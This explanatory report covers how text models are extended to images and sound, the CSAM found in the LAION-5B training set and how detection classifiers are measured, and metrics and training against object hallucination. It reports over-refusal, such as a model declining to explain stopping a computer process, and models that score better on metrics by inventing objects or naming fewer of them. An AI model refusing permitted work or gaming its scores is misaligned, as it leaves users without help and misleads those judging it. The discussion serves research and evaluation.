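# What separate data, metrics and safety testing multimodal models require

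## How text models are extended to images and sound

A multimodal model is an artificial intelligence model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio or video. Each kind is called a modality. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are multimodal, so a user can give them a photograph along with a question. Developers often build such a model by extending a large language model, which is a network trained on text. The text model comes with training data, metrics, safety measures and methods for explaining its answers. How much of this still works on a photograph or a voice depends partly on how developers extend the model.

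A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, in which each position uses information from the positions before it. It then gives a probability for every token that might come next, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process. The layers don't require the vectors to come from words, so the model can be extended to images and sound.

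### A vision encoder joined to a language model

The most common design combines a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors. The connector, which is much smaller, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors along with any text. The result is a vision-language model, a multimodal model that reads images and text and answers in text. Encoder-based designs remain the dominant approach to image understanding, according to the survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

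In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, questions about photographs, such as "What is on the bed?" for a picture of a bedroom. Software first crops each photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 pixels a side. The encoder then cuts the square into patches. This step goes back to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which showed that a network designed for text could classify images if patches took the place of words. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches of P by P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches. LLaVA-1.5 uses 14-pixel patches, so N = 336 × 336 / 14² = 576.

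The encoder makes a vector for each patch and lets every patch draw on every other, so the vector for a piece of blanket also carries some information about the room. The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give similar vectors to an image and its matching text. It produces 576 vectors, which the language model cannot use until the connector converts them. In the original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the connector was a single matrix multiplication, H = WZ. Z is the encoder's vectors, W is a matrix of learned numbers, and H is the converted vectors, which have the same length as word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 replaces W with a two-layer network, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) found to help.

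The software puts the 576 converted vectors in front of the few vectors for "What is on the bed?" and feeds the whole sequence to the language model. The model then processes the sequence as it would text. It writes "It is a" and then, if it answers correctly, the name of the object.

Neo and colleagues tested where in the sequence an object's identity is encoded. They replaced the vectors at and immediately around one small object, about 33 of the image's 576, with an average vector. LLaVA-1.5 then left the object out of 72% of the descriptions that had previously named it. They had selected images on which the model failed once noise covered the object, so the figure shows where the information is when the model uses the picture, but not how often the model uses it.

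The connector has to learn its conversion from examples. Liu and colleagues first froze the encoder and the language model, leaving both unchanged, and trained only the connector, W, on 595,000 captioned images. Then they trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 sample conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images. Few such examples existed in 2023, so they had a text-only version of GPT-4 write them from captions and object coordinates, without the images themselves.

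Newer models follow the same order on a far larger scale. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then all three parts on roughly 2.1 trillion more, including text-only data to preserve the model's language skills.

Models can handle sound the same way. The two smallest models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) have an audio encoder that processes a recording in 40-millisecond chunks and passes the resulting vectors to the language model.

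### One network trained on all modalities together

The second design trains one model from scratch on all its modalities at once, without a ready-made language model or vision encoder. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) calls this a native multimodal model. OpenAI built GPT-4o along these lines. The *GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a single network that processes text, images and audio and can produce all three.

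A language model can process images and sound without a separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 converts each patch of 48 by 48 pixels with a single matrix of 35 million parameters, whereas the larger Gemma 4 models use a 550-million-parameter encoder. For sound, it cuts the recording into 40-millisecond chunks, each containing 640 raw measurements of the sound wave, and converts those directly.

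Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage to separate encoders. For the same amount of computation, models with and without them performed about equally, though the encoder-free models did slightly better at small sizes. But the largest models had only about 4 billion active parameters. The researchers also trained both kinds from scratch, so the comparison leaves out the main attraction of separate encoders, which is that a developer can start from a finished language model.

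Models with and without a separate encoder may differ less internally than they appear to. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, gave the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 the same 1,000 speech recordings several times, each time with a different text or picture. Through the first 12 of its 48 layers, the vectors for the speech hardly changed, staying well above 0.9 on a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The researchers then processed each modality in isolation through the early layers before combining them. On questions that require both a picture and a recording, accuracy was the same as when the modalities were together from the start. The early layers had become an encoder without being designed as one, so even a single network can process sound separately from text at first.

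### Image generators driven by text

An image generator turns words into pixels. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes three typical parts. The first is a language model, in this case one that also accepts images, which turns the prompt into vectors. The second is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It starts from random noise and removes it gradually, guided by the vectors at each step. It does this on a compressed version of the image, which the third part, a decoder, expands into a full picture. The same kind of system can also edit images, as in *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which alters a picture if the request includes one and otherwise creates a new image.

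The language model does less here than in a vision-language model. It encodes the prompt but writes no reply, so it cannot write a refusal. Unless a separate chat model handles the request first, the developer has to block the prompt before generation or check the picture afterwards.

### What a text model already has

Each of the four things that come with a text model makes an assumption about its input.

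A text model learns by predicting the next word, so its training text already contains the right answers. Images don't provide answers this way, so developers need to pair them with text, and the text that websites attach to images is often poor. The Qwen Team had an earlier vision-language model rewrite captions in more detail, and it gathered some 30 million samples just for reading the writing in pictures. Data cleaning also has to cover both images and text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, needed one classifier for the questions and answers and another for the images to remove unsafe examples from LLaVA's training data.

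Metrics for text models rest on the assumption that the words of a question contain everything needed to answer it. The simplest metrics compare the model's answer with a stored correct one. When a question is about a photograph, an answer can be fluent and plausible but wrong about that photograph, and a score for similarity to a reference caption may miss the error. A model can also answer correctly without using the photograph, which accuracy alone cannot detect.

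Developers make models safer through safety training and through filters that run outside the model. Safety training follows pretraining, the long first phase of learning from raw data, and teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. For a text model, all the safety training examples are written. The simplest filter is a list of banned words. A more capable one is a safety classifier, a separate model that scores inputs or outputs for prohibited content. A word filter can't find banned words in a photograph of a written request, because the image file contains colour values, not characters. A developer can transcribe the writing in a picture, or the speech in a recording, and run the same filter on the transcript, but this won't catch a violent photograph with no writing in it or a threatening tone of voice.

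Explanation methods for text models often rely on the assumption that each position in the network stands for a word. The logit lens, for example, converts the vector at a position partway through the layers into the word it most favours. This yields nothing meaningful when applied to the connector's output, because those vectors correspond to no word. Neo and colleagues found that the vectors move towards words that fit the image in the later layers, although nobody had trained the model to do this, so the lens works on images in part of the network. Another common source of explanations is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Using it as an explanation means assuming that the text reflects what produced the answer, including whether an image contributed at all.

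### Measuring filters and refusals

Four measures common in safety tests can be defined with one example. Suppose a service that answers questions about images receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless. Its safety classifier flags 120 requests, 90 harmful and 30 harmless.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly bad, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of bad items that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Flagging everything would raise recall to 100% but cut precision to 10%, so neither number is very useful without the other.

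Refusal rate is the share of a set of requests that the model declines, so it depends on the set. If the model declines exactly the requests that the classifier flags, its refusal rate is 90% on the harmful requests, where higher is better, and 30 out of 900, or 3.3%, on the harmless ones, where lower is better. Each of those 30 is an over-refusal, meaning that the model declined a request it should have answered. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that will not explain how to "kill a Python process", which only means stopping a computer program.

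Precision also depends on how rare the harmful requests are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were harmful and the classifier made errors at the same rates, it would flag 9 harmful requests and 33 harmless ones, and precision would drop to 21%. A precision figure from text traffic may therefore be wrong for image traffic even if the classifier is equally good at both.

### Two expectations

One expectation is that multimodal models will apply what they learned from text to images and sound. The best reason to expect this is that the language model does the reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, it holds more than 95% of the parameters. Once a photograph has been converted into a sequence of vectors, it passes through the same layers as a sentence, so a model that learned from text not to mix bleach with ammonia should also recognize the danger when the two bottles appear in a picture. Some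 results support this expectation. *Lens* (2026) describes an image generator that encodes its prompts with a text-only language model and can follow prompts in languages for which it had no image-text training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's refusals carried over well from text to speech.

The opposing view is that a new modality needs its own data, metrics and safety testing because it brings new inputs, harms and errors. The strongest argument for this view is that text training contains no examples of them. The vectors a connector produces match no word in the vocabulary, so a model that learned from text to refuse harmful requests may not refuse them when they come as pictures. Lee and colleagues found that adding vision weakened refusals even when they had filtered the training data. Some problems also have no text equivalent, so nothing learned from text could transfer to them. Examples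 include imitating a stranger's voice and naming an object that is not in a photograph.

When a request has a text version, a tester can distinguish between the two views by giving it to the model once in writing and once as a picture or recording, then comparing the refusal rates. Roughly equal rates would support transfer, while a gap that persists until someone trains the model on the new modality would support the rival view. How the developer extended the model also matters, because a frozen language model keeps its behaviour on text, whereas training on images can overwrite some of it. The outcome may also differ among the four things a text model brings along. For example, a model could apply its knowledge to pictures while its word filter remained useless on them.

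## LAION-5B: abuse images in a training set

Image generators and vision encoders learn from pictures paired with text, too many for anyone to collect or inspect by hand. One of the largest public collections is LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher reported that it contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including images that child protection organisations had already catalogued. By then developers had used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators.

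### How LAION assembled and filtered the dataset

LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It collected the address of each image along with its alt text, a short description for people who cannot see the image. The result was a list of 5.5 billion pairs, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The list contains no images, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download them from the sites that host them. LAION could therefore delete a link to an illegal image, but it could not delete the image itself or recall copies that others had already downloaded.

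LAION filtered the data mainly with CLIP, the pair of networks that also supplied LLaVA's vision encoder. Its software used CLIP to compare each picture with its caption and dropped pairs that did not match well. Another classifier scored each image for likely sexual content, and LAION published the scores so that users could do their own filtering. When asked about illegal data, LAION said it had tried to remove illegal images but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to a 404 Media report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

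Neither filter was suited to finding abuse images. CLIP's score measures whether a caption fits its picture, and an illegal picture can have a fitting caption. A score for sexual content doesn't separate legal pornography from child sexual abuse, so it would be little help on an adult website, where nearly every picture would score highly. A search for banned words, the usual first step in filtering text, would have checked only the captions and missed any abuse image captioned with a first name or a file number.

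### The Stanford study

The study began in about September 2023. David Thiel, its author, recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that an outside party had told the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, about suspicious content in the training set after failing to get anyone to act on it. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined four search methods.

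The study relied mainly on hash matching, which finds copies of known images by comparing short digital fingerprints called hashes. Thiel's team submitted links from the dataset to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a hash of the picture at each link and compares it with the hashes of catalogued abuse images. PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The researchers did not have to look at the images, which was essential because most institutions in the United States may not legally view such material, even to verify it.

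Thiel also used cryptographic hashes, a stricter kind of fingerprint that changes completely if a single byte of the file changes. They match only exact copies, but an accidental match is almost impossible.

Both kinds of hash can find only images that someone has already catalogued. Thiel therefore also ran nearest-neighbour searches, which represent every picture as a vector and return the pictures whose vectors are most similar to that of a starting picture. A search that starts from a known abuse image may find an uncatalogued photograph that resembles it. The fourth method used machine-learning classifiers, which estimate from the picture itself how likely it is to show abuse. The searches and classifiers yield only candidates, so someone with the legal authority to view them had to check them. The team reported the links to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC),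 which receives such reports in the United States, and to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which confirmed matches where it could.

404 Media reported that the study identified 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008. The other 2,218 were neither confirmed nor ruled out. The validated images make up about one in every 5.5 million pairs. The true number could well be higher, because hash matching misses uncatalogued images and images that have gone offline can't be scanned. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, some matches came from ordinary platforms such as Reddit and WordPress, but a high percentage came from sites devoted to teen models or nudity.

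### From the dataset to the models

Stanford Internet Observatory's announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, went beyond these findings about the dataset and stated that popular image generators "are trained directly on CSAM". This is a reasonable inference. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset would have such images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. But Stable Diffusion's developers used parts of LAION-5B, and a scan of the public list of links can't establish which pictures a given model learned from.

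The images' effect on the models is even harder to determine. Stanford's earlier work had assumed that an image generator produces abuse imagery by combining two concepts, such as "child" and "explicit act", each of which it could learn from legal pictures. The 2023 report, in a passage quoted in The Blaze's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset*, raised the possibility that models also learn from the abuse images themselves. Repetition would make this worse, because a model is more likely to produce something resembling a picture that appears many times in its training data. In a 2024 case study for the Partnership on AI, Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child safety tools, called Stable Diffusion 1.5 a "uniquely high risk", partly because its training data contained CSAM and partly because that data also mixed explicit pictures of adults with harmless pictures of children.

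The direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the abuse images, and compare what they can produce. For ethical and legal reasons, researchers use stand-in concepts instead. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) used "child wearing glasses" as the concept to keep out of the models.

What a developer has to remove depends on which route matters more. Deleting a few thousand links would help a lot if models mostly learn from the abuse images, but not much if they mostly combine concepts. In that case, the developer would have to remove either the sexual images or the images of children. Removing the images of children is difficult at this scale. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* compared methods for finding children in captioned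 images and found that pictures and captions both helped. The best method detected 94% of the children but needed a lot of computing power. At that rate, if a dataset had 100 million pictures of children, 6 million would remain.

### The re-release and later checks

After the report, LAION withdrew LAION-5B and the older, smaller LAION-400M. Eight months later it released a cleaned version of LAION-5B called Re-LAION-5B. LAION cleaned the dataset by checking links against lists of known material rather than by building a better classifier. The lists came from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images. Deleting every match removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report, according to Data Phoenix's *LAION introduced Re-LAION-5B*.

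LAION describes the new version as free of the links to suspected CSAM that its partners had gathered up to July 2024. The claim has to be this narrow because the method can't find images that the partners had not listed. Many hundreds of the images that Thiel found were already known, so a basic comparison with existing lists would have caught them before LAION released anything.

Cleaning the list did not change models that already existed. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway took down an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion that week, but this did not remove copies already on people's computers. In November 2024, Thorn wrote that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular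 way to generate abuse imagery in dark web communities.

Developers now describe the kind of checks that LAION-5B lacked. OpenAI states in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that it avoids and filters CSAM when it selects training data. Its *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes matching the hashes of uploaded pictures against images flagged by its own staff or listed in Thorn's library, then using a Thorn classifier to detect new material. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes the same two checks on everything users provide. Generated images also need filters, since a model can produce abuse imagery from a harmless upload or without one.

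### Why new images need a classifier

A perceptual hash summarises a particular picture. PDQ, a free system from Meta, reduces each image to 256 bits and treats two images as copies if only a few bits differ. An image's hash enters the database only after someone has found the image and verified that it shows abuse. New photographs and newly generated images have not gone through this process, so the database has no hashes for them to match. Allowing more bits to differ wouldn't help, because pictures of different children in different rooms can show the same kind of abuse and have entirely different hashes, while a harmless holiday photograph may by chance be closer to a catalogued image than a new abuse image is.

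Hash matching recognises only known images, so it is more limited than a list of banned words, which can also flag new sentences containing those words. To judge a new picture, software has to interpret its contents, and a classifier built for text does not gain this ability when its developer adds image input. OpenAI's general moderation tool accepts text and images, but its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns developers that the tool is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

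OpenAI released such a detector on 16 November 2026. It scores images for likely abuse, separately indicates whether they may be AI-generated, and is free to organisations OpenAI has vetted. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model and where it performs poorly. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this is the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free software for online safety teams and was a launch partner, so it has an interest in the classifier's success.

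### Training data and labels

Training data is the first obstacle to building a detector, because possessing the images is a crime in most of the world. A company cannot gather examples from the web as LAION did, or pay crowd workers to label them. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases. Few organisations could make such an arrangement. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes the market for these detectors as among the most concentrated in technology.

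Labelling is also difficult. For ordinary pictures, a developer can have one model write captions to train another, as the Qwen Team did. Labels for abuse detection require trained specialists to judge a person's age and whether a picture meets a definition of abuse, and the field has no common standard for these judgements. Rodriguez and colleagues note that classifiers trained on another country's archive, such as the United Kingdom's Child Abuse Image Database, may perform quite differently.

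### Uneven detection across groups

OpenAI tested the classifier separately by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It also did worse on images of the youngest children.

An overall recall figure could easily have hidden this. If a test set held 1,000 abuse images, 100 of them tagged as Black, and recall was 61.3% on those and 88% on the rest, overall recall would be about 85%, close to the recall for every other group.

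The figures don't explain the gap. The training material may have contained too few such images, or the cases may have differed in another way, such as picture quality. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. They credit OpenAI for publishing the disparity and argue that it should now investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. It is unknown whether rival detectors are fairer, because their developers publish no comparable figures. Co-author Camille François works at ROOST, but the article's criticism is specific and is based on OpenAI's own numbers.

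### Rare images and false alarms

Precision falls as harmful items become rarer, and abuse images are very rare among ordinary uploads. Suppose that 1,000,000 images include 10 abusive ones. If the classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless images, it finds 9 of the 10 abusive images and also flags about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Abusive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
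| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 998,990 | about 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9 out of 1,009, or 0.9%. If a developer tested the same classifier on 1,000 abusive and 1,000 harmless images, the classifier would flag 900 abusive images and 1 harmless one, and precision would be 99.9%. ROOST notes that OpenAI warns in its card of this difference between precision on test data and on real traffic.

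For this reason, the most useful result in the launch material comes from images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse. In the example above, reducing the share of harmless images flagged from 0.1% to 0.05% would cut the total flagged from 1,009 to 509, including the same 9 abusive images.

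This greatly reduces the burden on the people who have to look at the flagged images. We can infer little about recall from it, however, because two tools that find the same number of abusive images may be missing many of the same ones, and nobody knows how many abusive images a stream of real uploads contains.

Three companies that tested the classifier early each measured something different. At fal, which runs image and video generators for other businesses, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. That figure is the classifier's precision on high-confidence flags only. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of drawings and animations that sexualise children, which is recall on one type of material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier. OpenAI has not yet tested the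 classifier on video. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, which would at least let buyers compare detectors.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on where a developer uses the classifier. On uploads, each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and may put an innocent user under suspicion. In a training set, the developer can delete whatever the classifier flags. At the error rates in the example, a scan of all 5.5 billion pictures in LAION-5B would wrongly flag about 5.5 million, too many for any team to review but only 0.1% of the data. A developer could therefore set the threshold much lower for training data than for uploads and catch more of the abusive images. But if the developer deletes them unseen, nobody reports the new ones or looks for the children in them.

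## Captions that name objects absent from the picture

A vision-language model can describe a photograph fluently and still mention something that isn't there, such as a dog beside a man sitting alone. Researchers call this error object hallucination. It differs from a mirage, in which a model describes an image that nobody supplied. Metrics designed for text often miss invented objects, so researchers had to devise metrics to detect them and collect training data to reduce them.

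### Why word overlap misses the error

The simplest way to score a caption is to count the words it shares with a reference caption written by a person. Suppose a picture shows a man alone on a park bench, and the reference is "a man sits on a bench in a park". One model writes "a man sits on a bench in a park with a dog". Nine of its 12 words match the reference, or 75%. Another model writes "someone resting on a bench outdoors". This caption is true, but only 3 of its 6 words match, or 50%. The gap is wider if the score is the share of the reference's words that each caption includes, because the false caption includes all 9 and the true one only 3.

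The false caption would get the same score if there really were a dog in the picture, because the reference doesn't mention one. This is less of a problem in translation, where the reference should contain everything that the translation does, so an extra animal is almost certainly a mistake. A reference caption describes only part of what a picture shows, so an object it doesn't mention may still be in the picture.

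The metrics researchers used for captions are more refined, but they have the same weakness. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) examined three of them: METEOR, which comes from machine translation, and CIDEr and SPICE, which are specific to captions. All three penalise wrong words, but a caption with enough right words can still score well. For a photograph of a woman talking on a phone, one model wrongly added that she was sitting on a bench. CIDEr gave this caption 0.87 and a correct one 0.54. SPICE also scored the false caption higher, while METEOR scored the correct one slightly higher. Over many captions, the correlation between these scores and the absence of invented objects was between 0.17 and 0.32, where 1 would be perfect.

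A weak metric does more harm when developers train a model to maximise it. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioning models with versions trained to raise their CIDEr scores. After this training, three of the five invented objects more often, one showed no change and one invented them less often. In the worst case, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%, even though the CIDEr score improved from 107.6 to 117.2.

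### CHAIR: checking captions against the picture's contents

The same researchers proposed a metric called CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It compares the objects in a caption with a list of the objects in the picture, and it has two versions:

CHAIRi = invented object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

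The lists of objects come from COCO, a collection of photographs in which people outlined objects of 80 types and wrote captions. Software uses a list of synonyms to match the words of a caption to these types, so that "player" counts as a person, and it avoids counting a "hot dog" as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in either the outlines or the human captions. Both sources are needed because the outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, and caption writers leave out much of what they see.

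"Park" isn't one of the 80 types, so the false caption in the example mentions three objects: a person, a bench and a dog.

| | "…in a park with a dog" (false) | "someone resting on a bench outdoors" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Caption words found in the reference | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Invented object mentions (CHAIRi) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Contains an invented object (CHAIRs) | yes (100%) | no (0%) |

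This counts "someone" as a person. For the two captions together, CHAIRi is 1 in 5, or 20%, and CHAIRs is 1 in 2, or 50%.

Rohrbach and colleagues found that 7.4% to 17.7% of captions for the standard COCO test images named an object that wasn't in the picture, depending on the model. To look for the cause, they trained one network to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The captioning models that named the most absent objects tended to make errors that the words-only network would also have made. One wrote "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork, because "fork" is a likely word to end that sentence. Almost every model named dining tables more than any other absent object, often after the word "sitting".

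These were small captioning models. Large language models are much better at predicting plausible words, which may also lead them to name objects that are absent. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied CHAIR to five vision-language models and found that most did worse than the small models. When asked for a short caption, LLaVA named an absent object 32.7% of the time, compared with 13.0% for OSCAR, a smaller and older model. The researchers suspected the training data, because GPT-4 had written LLaVA's sample conversations without access to the images and may have invented some details.

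They also found that CHAIR depends heavily on the prompt. When they asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", LLaVA's captions grew from 64 words to 91 and its CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. LLaVA did slightly better than MultiModal-GPT when asked for a caption, but slightly worse when asked for a description. CHAIR also relies on handmade rules for matching words to objects, which don't always suit the way newer models write.

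### POPE: asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues proposed an alternative, Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE), which replaces the caption with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" This way, the length of an answer and the parsing of its words don't matter. The standard version has six questions for each of 500 COCO photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

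The choice of absent objects largely determines how hard the test is. If a photograph shows a keyboard on a desk, a model can rule out a giraffe simply because the two rarely appear together. A computer mouse is a much better test, because a model that relies on what usually accompanies a keyboard will answer yes. POPE therefore has three variants, in which the absent objects are random, the most common in the dataset (popular), or the ones that most often accompany the objects in the picture (adversarial). InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, answered 88.7% of the random questions correctly, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones. The pictures and the questions about present objects were the same each time, so the 14-point decline comes entirely from the choice of absent objects.

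POPE also showed that some models hardly used the picture to answer. LLaVA answered yes to between 95% and 99% of the questions, and MultiModal-GPT to practically all of them. Always answering yes gives an accuracy of 50%, because half the objects are present. It gives a higher score on POPE's main metric, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, F1 is 66.7%. LLaVA's F1 was between 67% and 69%.

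This weakens one argument for POPE, that it is less sensitive to wording than CHAIR. The researchers phrased the questions to LLaVA in four ways, and its F1 varied by only two points. But a model that nearly always says yes will score about 67% whatever the wording. Their check on whether the answers match what models write is more convincing. InstructBLIP answered no when asked about 1,303 objects, and it mentioned none of them in its captions.

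POPE became a standard test, but some of its labels are wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine all 500 photographs. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. The original annotators had, for example, labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and missed people standing in the background. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of models considerably, with InternVL2.5-26B falling from first place to tenth out of 17.

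Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026), which describes a system for choosing where in an image to look, reports that POPE marked as wrong 234 answers given after a single look. Under the corrected labels, 137 were right and 41 concerned ambiguous questions, leaving 56 real errors. Even with correct labels, POPE no longer separates good models well, because many exceed 90% on both kinds of question. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding tests with harder absent objects.

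### Training on corrected descriptions

Developers commonly improve text models by having annotators mark the better of two answers, then training the model to produce more answers like it. Comparisons of text alone can't teach a model that a dog is missing from a photograph, so the annotators have to see the image. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *RLHF-V* that ranking whole answers works poorly even when annotators can see the image. One long description may get the dog right and the clock wrong while the other does the reverse, and annotators often can't agree on which is better. Even when they agree, their choice doesn't identify the wrong words or give the correct time.

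Their annotators therefore corrected the answers that Muffin, an open vision-language model, gave to about 1,400 prompts, rewriting only the parts that contradicted the picture. The answers averaged 64 words and needed an average of 2.65 corrections. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers. Most of the rest concerned attributes and actions. Each original and its corrected version form a pair that differs only where the original was wrong.

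The researchers trained Muffin on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for text models. For each pair, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(bad)/π₀(bad)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, given the picture and the question, and π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when, relative to the frozen copy, the model makes the corrected answer more likely and the original answer less likely. In the variant, each corrected word counts five times as much as an unchanged one. If 10 words of a 64-word answer are corrections, they carry 48% of the weight instead of 16%.

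Training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. On Object HalBench, which checks detailed descriptions of COCO photographs, the share of answers with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. People also checked answers to a more varied set of 146 prompts, and the share with object errors fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The second drop is smaller and is based on few cases, roughly 49 answers before training and 32 after, but the people checking didn't rely on software to recognise the objects.

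Most of the improvement came from the data. Ordinary DPO, without the extra weight on corrected words, gave the same 21.9%. Muffin had also received extra training on ordinary questions and answers about images, but that training alone left object errors at 34.3%, though it reduced errors overall. Errors fell more slowly when the researchers replaced their corrections with 2,200 rankings of whole answers from another project.

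The corrections also made the model less likely to name objects that are typical of a scene but absent from the picture. Yu and colleagues measured how often models wrongly named the ten most common living-room objects. LLaVA-1.5 did so in 25.2% of cases across all pictures and in 41.8% for pictures of living rooms. The corrected model's rates were 5.5% and 8.0%.

Later work has largely replaced the human annotators with other models. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Nam and Jeong (2026) had LLaVA-1.5 describe each photograph several times and gave the descriptions to an image generator. A larger vision-language model compared the generated pictures with the photograph and listed the objects that recurred. LLaVA-1.5 then wrote new descriptions with this list as a hint, and the larger model picked a well-grounded one and a poorly grounded one as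 a training pair. After DPO on these pairs, the share of answers with an invented object on Object HalBench fell from 51.3% to 4.0%, without any hints at test time. CHAIRi on AMBER, a separate benchmark, fell from 7.9% to 1.8%. The model also improved on general tests of visual understanding, so it had not simply become more cautious. However, the main comparison doesn't include how many real objects it still named.

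### Lower scores from naming fewer objects

That omission matters because CHAIR doesn't penalize leaving things out. A model that describes a crowded street as "a man" gets a perfect score. Rohrbach and colleagues accepted this, arguing that captions are summaries and citing research in which many visually impaired people valued correctness over completeness. The choice became more questionable once developers began training models to score well.

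*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) tested four versions of LLaVA-1.5 that other researchers had trained on preference data. The table gives the results on 500 COCO photographs. Recall is the share of the objects present that a model names.

| Model | CHAIRi | Recall | Object types per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
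| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

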